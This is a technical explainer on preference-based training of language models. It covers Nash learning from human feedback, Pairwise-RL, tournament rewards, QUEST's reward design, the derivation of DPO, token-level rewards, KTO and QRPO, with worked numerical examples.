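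We also can't measure how cyclic people's preferences are from the size of the cyclic part in a trained hybrid, because that part separates cleanly from the ordinary ranking only if the vectors average zero. In one of the Gemma models, Huang and colleagues found an average of (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may include some of the ordinary ranking.

LLM judges produce cycles, as Tripathi and colleagues found with Llama 3, but those are probably errors. A preference model that can represent cycles would learn to reproduce them, whereas a single score would average them out. Psychologists have debated since at least the 1960s whether individual people have cyclic preferences, though groups certainly can. But none of these experiments measured how often people's choices between a language model's answers form a cycle. The better-supported reasons for judging two answers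 together are that direct comparison can be more accurate, and that win rates can fail to fit a single score even without a cycle, as with the three wedding toasts.

### Training against an opponent

A policy $\pi$ can learn from a preference model if each of its answers is compared with another answer. The policy gives an answer $y$, a second policy $\pi'$ gives an answer $y'$ to the same prompt, and the reward for $y$ is $P(y\succ y')$. The average of this reward over both policies' answers is $\pi$'s win rate against $\pi'$, $P(\pi\succ\pi')$.

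Against a fixed opponent, every answer has an average win rate that can serve as an ordinary reward, but the result depends on the opponent chosen. In the 70 per cent cycle, A is the best reply to a policy that always answers B, C is the best reply to A, and B is the best reply to C. A policy repeatedly retrained against its latest rival can therefore cycle through the three answers forever.

Munos and colleagues look instead for a policy that no rival can beat:

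$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. When both players use $\pi^*$, each wins half the time. In the 70 per cent cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Any fixed answer then wins 70 per cent of the time against one of the three, 30 per cent against another and 50 per cent against itself, for an average of 50 per cent. Munos and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

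They give an example with three types of rater and three answers, X, Y and Z. Of 100 raters, 32 always prefer Y to X, 34 always prefer X to Z, and 34 always prefer Z to Y. Each rater chooses at random for the other pairs. Y therefore beats X in 32 + 68/2 = 66 per cent of comparisons.

| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
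| X | 50% | 34% | 67% | 50.3% | 34% |
| Y | 66% | 50% | 33% | 49.7% | 34% |
| Z | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50.0% | 32% |

X has the highest average, so it gets the highest Bradley–Terry score. A policy that maximises this score always answers X, although raters prefer Y to X by almost two to one. If the group that prefers Y to X grew slightly larger than the others, the policy would switch entirely to Y. The equilibrium mixes all three answers in nearly equal shares, and its probabilities change only gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of the raters.

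The contrast is much weaker under a KL penalty. X's score is only 0.03 higher than Y's, so moving away from the reference policy gains little. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the score-maximising policy would also be a mixture, giving X, Y and Z about 38, 29 and 33 per cent of the time.

An equilibrium doesn't always protect minorities, either. If one answer beats every rival, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to give that answer every time, however narrow the majority. In the wedding example, that answer is the toast with the joke.

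### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm for finding the equilibrium is called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. It repeats three operations, with a step size $\eta$:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture gives an answer a probability proportional to $\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$.
2. Compute each answer's win rate against answers drawn from the mixture.
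3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each answer by $\exp(\eta\times\text{win rate})$, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This gives the next policy.

The table shows one step for the 70 per cent cycle, with a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mixture with the reference policy | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
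| Win rate against the mixture | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Next policy | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

C gains because it beats A, the most common answer. As C becomes more common, B will start to gain. The pull of the reference policy makes these swings smaller and smaller until all three answers have equal probability, whereas without it the policy would keep cycling among them.

If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. With many older methods for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing every past version of a large language model would be impractical. But the bound is loose. With β = 0.1, it doesn't fall below 0.1 until about 8,000 steps.

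A language model has too many possible answers for these exact calculations, so Munos and colleagues sample one answer, $y$, from the policy and another, $y'$, from the mixture. The reward for $y$ is $P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12$, less the KL penalty. They form the mixture one token at a time, which produces a slightly different distribution from mixing whole answers. They also take only one gradient step before updating the opponent. The convergence proof doesn't cover this practical version.

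"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested its method on summaries of Reddit posts, varying how much of the reference policy was mixed into the opponent. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model than those used in training, compared the resulting summaries with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward model.

| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the policy trained on a reward model |
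|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points, so a win rate of 51.9 per cent could be a tie. The margin doesn't include differences between training runs, and these might explain why the win rate falls from 59.8 to 51.9 and then rises to 56.1. The best of eight settings will also look good partly by luck. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show how to apply the method, not to prove it superior.

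The result for the last row is clearer. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94.3 per cent of the time. The policy trained on the reward model beat the reference policy 99.0 per cent of the time, although it hadn't trained against it. Munos and colleagues suspect that the first policy learned to exploit errors in the preference model. A policy also learns little from a weak opponent once it wins almost every comparison.

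### Scoring highly and winning often

Maximising a score and maximising wins can be different goals even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have true scores of 0, log 9 (2.20) and log 2 (0.69). The answer scoring 2.20 is best by either standard, so an unconstrained policy should always give it. But suppose the policy must give the answer scoring 0 twice as often as the answer scoring 2.20.

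A policy that gives only those two answers has an average score of 2.20/3 = 0.73. One that always gives the remaining answer has an average of 0.69, which is lower. Yet it wins two thirds of its comparisons with the answer that scores 0 and 2/11 of those with the answer that scores 2.20, so its overall win rate is

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac23+\tfrac13\times\tfrac{2}{11}=\tfrac{50}{99}\approx 50.5\%$$

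The disagreement arises because a win counts the same however far ahead the answer is, whereas a higher score always raises the average. The margin here is tiny but can be much larger. For example, a mixture of answers scoring 0 and 9 that averages 3 still loses 62 per cent of its comparisons to an answer that scores 2.5.

A KL penalty has a similar effect to the constraint because it penalises some combinations of answers, so the two goals can also lead to different models in ordinary training. A developer who wants most users to prefer the new model should maximise wins, while one who thinks a few excellent answers can make up for many mediocre ones should maximise the score.

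### Win probability against a fixed anchor

Finding an equilibrium requires an opponent that changes during training. Xu and colleagues' simpler method, Pairwise-RL, uses one fixed answer per prompt, called the anchor, as the opponent. They sample several answers from the model after supervised fine-tuning and use a single-answer reward model to choose the best one as the anchor. During training, the reward for a new answer is the probability that it beats the anchor, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers. This gives each answer a numerical reward, so they can use PPO.

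The reward can't exceed 1, so it rises more slowly as an answer becomes more likely to beat the anchor. If the log-odds of beating the anchor go from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but if they go from 4 to 5, it rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy and the anchor are close. Xu and colleagues argue that this discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model on prompts where it already does well.

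The choice of anchor affects the result. In experiments with a smaller model, the average benchmark score was 39.2 with one random answer as the anchor, 40.7 with the best of five, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the final drop to the reward model that picked the anchors, which becomes less trustworthy when it selects from more answers. Even the worst of five made a better anchor (40.1) than a random answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the worst answer varies less between prompts, so a given probability of winning against it has a more consistent meaning.

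PPO's critic poses a further problem because it has to predict a reward that depends on an anchor the policy never sees. Giving the critic the anchor as an extra input raised the mathematics score from 34.0 to 36.4 and the coding score from 15.8 to 18.9.

A model with 70 billion parameters averaged 52.3 on the company's own tests when trained with Pairwise-RL, against 50.9 with ordinary PPO. Pairwise-RL did better on six of eight public benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (55.1 against 52.1), and worse on two, including a coding test (45.9 against 47.4). The comparison doesn't show which change helped, because Pairwise-RL judges two answers together and also uses an anchor and a bounded reward. A Bradley–Terry model can also use an anchor and a bounded reward, as $\sigma(r_y-r_{\text{anchor}})$, and testing that combination would show how much the joint judgement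 adds.

### Win rates within a group

Methods that sample several answers to each prompt can compare those answers with one another. An answer's reward is its win rate against the rest of its group, which estimates how often it beats another answer from the current policy. This is self-play, so the competing answers improve as the policy does.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses these win rates to train a new policy, making $\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ for each answer proportional to its win rate minus one half. Zhang and colleagues compared their General Preference Model with a Bradley–Terry model by using each to train policies with SPPO and with a variant that replaces win rates with log-odds. After three rounds, the policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But they also wrote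 longer answers, which LLM judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 43.0 per cent with ordinary SPPO and 44.75 per cent with a schedule that introduces the cyclic part gradually. In round $t$, the schedule multiplies the ordinary score by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. Because the best policy learned mostly from the ordinary score, its result is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps.

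### Tournaments

Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 judgements. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number with knock-out tournaments. In the simplest design, an LLM judge compares the answers in random pairs, picks each winner according to a rubric, and then compares the winners in pairs until one is left, which takes seven judgements. Each win earns a point, so the champion gets 3, the losing finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0.

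A good answer can score zero if it meets the eventual winner in the first round, so the researchers run several tournaments with new random pairings and add up the points. They then rescale the totals so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest 1, and use these as rewards in GRPO.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search the web and write research reports, and tested it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks.

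| Reward | Judgements per prompt | Training time for the first pass | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (mean of five methods) | – | 11 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
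| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

After one pass, three tournaments, with 21 comparisons, beat the full set of 28 by 6 points. After two passes, the same setting was nearly 3 points behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but most results come from a single run, and random variation would produce a similar pattern. It would be odd for 21 comparisons to be more informative than all 28, unless the way of awarding points itself helps.

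The best score after two passes was 55.1, from a design in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four, with eight repeats and 24 judgements in all. Yang and colleagues report a lead of 4.5 points over the strongest alternative, which they take to be the win rate over all pairs. The lead is actually 4.4 points, because a method based on separate scores, which normalises each criterion's reward on its own, reached 50.7. Yang and colleagues also used test scores to choose the design from ten, and the same Qwen model was the judge in both training and testing. The advantage of comparisons over separate scores is therefore less certain than the averages in the table suggest.

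Tournaments also have trouble with equally good answers. If all eight reports deserve the same reward, the judge must still pick winners, and rescaling stretches any resulting differences to the full range from 0 to 1. Running more tournaments reduces the random differences in points, but rescaling enlarges them again.

### Why QUEST changed its reward twice

Separate scores and plain verdicts can both fail to tell a policy's answers apart. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, ran into both problems when they trained open models to research questions on the web. They needed an LLM judge for tasks that call for a report, because they had no correct answer to check against.

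Xie and colleagues first had the judge score each report separately, marking each criterion in a rubric as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). In about half of cases, the total was close to the maximum, so it couldn't distinguish good reports from poor ones. The researchers suspect that the judge gave high scores because it had nothing to compare the report with.

They then had a stronger teacher model write a report for each task, and asked the judge whether the policy's report beat the teacher's (1), tied with it (0.5) or lost to it (0). The policy was still weaker than the teacher and lost nearly every time, so almost all rewards were 0. In GRPO, this is as uninformative as giving every report full marks.

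The design they adopted combines a comparison with graded scores. The judge reads the policy's report and a reference report together, and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average turns these into an overall score between 0 and 1 for each report, $J_{\text{policy}}$ and $J_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy's relative score is

$$\frac{J_{\text{policy}}}{J_{\text{policy}}+J_{\text{ref}}}$$

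A relative score of 0.5 means that the reports are equally good. Xie and colleagues convert it to one of five reward levels:

| Relative score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

Suppose the reference report scores 0.80 and two of the policy's reports score 0.72 and 0.62. In a plain comparison, both would lose and get 0. Their relative scores are 0.474 and 0.437, which the table converts to rewards of 0.5 and 0.25, so the policy can learn that the first is better. A quarter of the final reward depends on how many of the report's citations support its claims. That part is multiplied by the reward from the table, so accurate citations can't earn a bad report a high reward.

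Under the new design, a report that scores less than about 74 per cent of the reference's score gets no reward, and one that matches or exceeds the reference gets the full reward. If the policy overtook its reference, all its reports would again get the full reward, and the developers would need a better reference or higher thresholds.

Xie and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the final design substantially improved the model's reports. They rejected the earlier designs in preliminary experiments and didn't train comparable policies with all three, so the size of the final design's advantage over the other two is unknown. They also tried DPO on pairs of reports built from the rubric scores, but training was unstable, tended to overfit and brought no improvement. They suspect that small differences in rubric scores often didn't correspond to real differences between long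 reports, which would have made many of the labels unreliable.

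## How direct preference optimisation is derived from the reinforcement learning objective

The reinforcement learning step searches for the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. If we know the reward, a formula gives this policy exactly. DPO rearranges the formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. This lets developers write the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy and train the policy on labelled pairs.

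### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues solve it with a method from earlier work. Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

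This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no effect on the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

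The table applies this to the three replies to the student's email, with β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | 1.48 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Optimal probability (after dividing by Z = 2.79) | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Implicit reward | 0.97 | −0.03 | −1.03 |

The optimal policy's objective value is log 2.79, or 1.027. The policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which did best at β = 1 in the opening comparison, reaches 1.025, so it was close to the optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer A more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

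For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, and the second depends only on the prompt. In the example, the second term is 1.03, and adding it to the implicit rewards in the last row of the table gives back 2, 1 and 0.

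The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

The implicit rewards of A and B differ by 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1, so the probability that A is preferred to B is 0.73, the same as with the true rewards.

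Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward, which nobody knows. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-\hat r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

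This is the loss of a ranking reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference policy. Training doesn't require sampling or a critic.

### The gradient and the role of β

The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-\hat r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)\Big]$$

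Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction to this gradient, so it raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. As in a ranking reward model, the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the model's probability that the rejected answer is better. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, which makes all implicit rewards zero.

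Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number for each of the three email replies, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, one label preferring A to B raises A's number by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. The probabilities of A, B and C move from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.33, 0.18 and 0.49. The gap between the implicit rewards of A and B grows from 0 to 1, so a second identical label would have a weight of only 0.27.

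Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without this weighting. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering the rejected answer's indefinitely. On summarisation, the resulting policy filled its answers with dozens of repetitions of the word "when". Unlikelihood training also has no reference policy, so the missing weighting may not be the only cause.

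The strength of the penalty determines how far a given set of labels moves the policy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ideal result for a pair in which people prefer A with probability $p$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

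If 73 per cent of people prefer A, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to B as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

### What kind of reward DPO has

DPO's implicit reward is a ranking-type score. It gives each answer one number, fitted only to comparisons, and the developers store it in the policy and the reference policy instead of in a separate network. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes no set of Bradley–Terry preferences. As long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability, each reward function is equivalent to exactly one implicit reward, the one for which

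$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=1$$

This condition fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, but it doesn't create an absolute scale. True rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would produce the same implicit rewards as 2, 1 and 0. An implicit reward above zero therefore means only that the policy now gives the answer more often than the reference policy did, not that the answer is acceptable.

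DPO's implicit reward gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time, the best fit gives all three the same implicit reward. The condition above then forces that reward to be zero, so the ideal DPO policy for these labels is the reference policy.

The implicit reward also differs from the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

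| | Reward in reinforcement learning | Implicit reward in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An environment, a program or a trained reward model | The policy's own probabilities, compared with the reference policy's |
| Answers scored during training | New answers from the policy | The labelled answers in the dataset |
| During policy training | Usually fixed | Changes with every update |

In reinforcement learning, the reward is fixed, and training moves the policy towards the best policy for that reward. In DPO, the policy is always the best policy for its current implicit reward, because we defined the implicit reward that way. Before training, for example, every answer has an implicit reward of zero, and the best policy for a reward of zero everywhere is the reference policy. Training changes the reward to fit the labels, and the best policy changes with it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna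 and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO doesn't train a policy to maximise reward. A growing gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected answers is therefore evidence of a better fit to the labels, but only weak evidence about the quality of new answers.

After training, developers can use the implicit reward to score new answers, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. Chen and colleagues used it to find near-ties in a dataset of summaries. They trained a model with DPO, treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each prompt as a tie, and removed these pairs, which made up about 15 per cent of the data. A policy trained on the rest wrote better summaries.

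### Rewards for single tokens

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is also a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

*From r to Q* shows that each token's term has a meaning for an optimal policy, even though the labels apply only to whole answers. Let $V$ be the value of an answer. For a complete answer, $V$ is its reward. For an unfinished one, $V$ is β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference policy might finish it. If only complete answers earn a reward, each token's term is the change in $V$ that the token causes.

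The email example shows this if we treat each reply as one or two choices. The policy opens with an apology or the brush-off, and after an apology it either gives a new date or doesn't.

| Choice | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with an apology | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Open with the brush-off | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| After an apology, give a date | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
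| After an apology, give no date | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.52 |

The credit for the full apology is 0.50 for its opening and 0.48 for the date, which add up to its implicit reward of 0.97, apart from rounding. Opening with an apology raises $V$ from 1.03 to 1.52, and giving the date raises it to 2. The credit depends on what the reference policy would have done. If the reference policy always gave a date after an apology, the credit for the date would be zero, because it would already be included in the credit for the opening.

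In reinforcement learning, this change in value is called the advantage, and the Q-function gives the expected total future reward after each choice. The paper's title refers to its proof that a language model's raw scores for the next token are the optimal Q-function for some reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of an answer, equates the log-ratio with a Q-value, but the log-ratio is the advantage. The survey also suggests that credit assignment may be a by-product of preference training. That would follow if training reached the optimum, but a policy trained on a limited set of pairs may rank most pairs correctly and still assign credit badly.

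Evidence on whether trained models assign token rewards to the right words is mixed. In *From r to Q*, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job and changed it to describe a $250,000 offer for a management position. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors and barely changed elsewhere. The example is hand-picked, and the paper calls its evidence qualitative. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examined the token rewards for another pair of answers and found them imprecise. *Se-DPO* (2026) found limited overlap between the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards earlier in training and the top fifth at the end. Token rewards taken from a half-trained policy may therefore credit the wrong words.

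The token-level view also predicts that searching for a more probable answer under a DPO policy is the same as searching for a higher reward, less the KL penalty. *From r to Q* tested this with beam search, which extends several likely partial answers at once. On 256 Reddit posts, keeping five partial answers raised the policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

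### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

| Task | Model | Measure | DPO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue film reviews positively | GPT-2 Large | Sentiment classifier's score at a given KL divergence | Highest throughout | PPO, lower throughout |
| Summarise Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion | Win rate against human-written summaries | 61% | PPO, 57% |
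| Summarise news articles, without further training | The same policies | Win rate against the dataset's summaries | 36% | PPO, 26% |
| Answer a single question or request | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Win rate against the dataset's chosen answers | Above 50% | Best of 128 answers, similar or lower |

The film reviews provided the most controlled test because the sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It also beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since that version of PPO used the true reward, its lower scores must reflect how well it optimised the objective, and better tuning might have raised them.

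GPT-4 judged the outputs for the other three tasks. In a separate check on Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4's judgements matched theirs in 67 to 70 per cent of those comparisons, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with one another in 65 per cent.

The dialogue experiment has no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't get it to outperform the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model without fine-tuning. As a rough substitute for PPO, they had a reward model choose the best of 128 answers. The results established that DPO was a serious and much simpler alternative to PPO, but the experiments were too small and too dependent on one implementation of PPO to show which method is better for current models.

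### Ties and rankings

Chen and colleagues note that the step from policy to reward doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO can use other models of preference. They adopted two older models that allow ties. In one of these, the Rao–Kupper model, a rater declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, so A wins with probability $\sigma(\hat r_A-\hat r_B-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=\log 3$, two equally good answers each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. Training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls the two implicit rewards together. In experiments on translation and summarisation, ordinary DPO produced a worse policy when the training data included tied pairs, in which the winner was chosen arbitrarily or was barely ahead. The versions that recognised ties could use the same pairs without making the policy worse.

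For a full ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$, Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the Plackett–Luce model:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

The prompt's constant cancels at every stage, and with two answers the loss is the same as DPO's. Before training, each of the six possible orders of the three email replies has a probability of 1/6. Under the optimal policy, the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.49, as it does with the true rewards.

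Rankings may contain errors, particularly when a reward model produces them. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) guard against this by adding $(1-\rho)$ times the loss for the recorded ranking to $\rho$ times the loss for the ranking that gives the highest loss. Eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 ways, but they prove that the highest-loss ranking always lists the answers from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so it can be found by sorting. In their experiments, this method mostly preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

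Other ranking methods from the same period did not use a reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two, RRHF and PRO, that score an answer by its average log-probability per token. The derivation from the penalised objective doesn't apply to them.

### Single labels of good or bad

A chosen and a rejected answer may both be better than what the policy usually gives, yet DPO still pushes them apart. KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only single answers labelled good or bad, such as a user's thumbs up or down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With equal weights for both labels, the losses are

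$$\ell_{\text{good}}=1-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\beta z_0\big),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=1-\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\hat r(x,y)\big)$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. For the optimal policy in the email example, it is 0.32. Labelling A good gives a loss of 1 − σ(0.97 − 0.32) = 0.34, and labelling C bad gives 1 − σ(0.32 + 1.03) = 0.21. KTO estimates $z_0$ with little compute by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

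KTO also gives very surprising labels little weight, while DPO gives them almost full weight. In DPO, a pair in the wrong order by 5 points has a weight of 0.99. In KTO, an answer 5 points on the wrong side of the reference point has a weight of 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

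Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each labelled pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO at all sizes. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples and gave the rest more weight.

The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.0 per cent before this training, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. When trained on only one answer from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0. The result depends on the settings, since raising KTO's β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut its score to 45.0. In another test, KTO with one answer per prompt won 63 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 60, but the margin of error was nearly 4 points.

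The researchers also prove that DPO can favour an answer that only a minority prefers. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. With β = 1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5, so B remains more likely if the reference policy made it more than 1.5 times as likely as A. KTO's updates keep raising A relative to B. However, reinforcement learning with the same reward and KL penalty has the same optimum as DPO, so the penalty causes this result. At β = 0.1, B would remain more likely only if the reference policy favoured it by more than 58 to 1.

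### Numerical rewards and rating gaps

Training directly on one answer's numerical reward is harder, because there is no second answer to cancel $\beta\log Z(x)$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, 2025) calculate that estimating $Z(x)$ from samples could take about $10^{40}$ answers at $\beta = 0.1$ if rewards follow a normal distribution. It could take this many because $Z(x)$ is an average dominated by very rare answers with very high rewards.

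Their method, QRPO, avoids the problem by replacing an answer's reward with its quantile, $q$, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ has a known value, $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The loss is the squared error

$$\ell_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\big(q-\beta\log Z-\hat r(x,y)\big)^2$$

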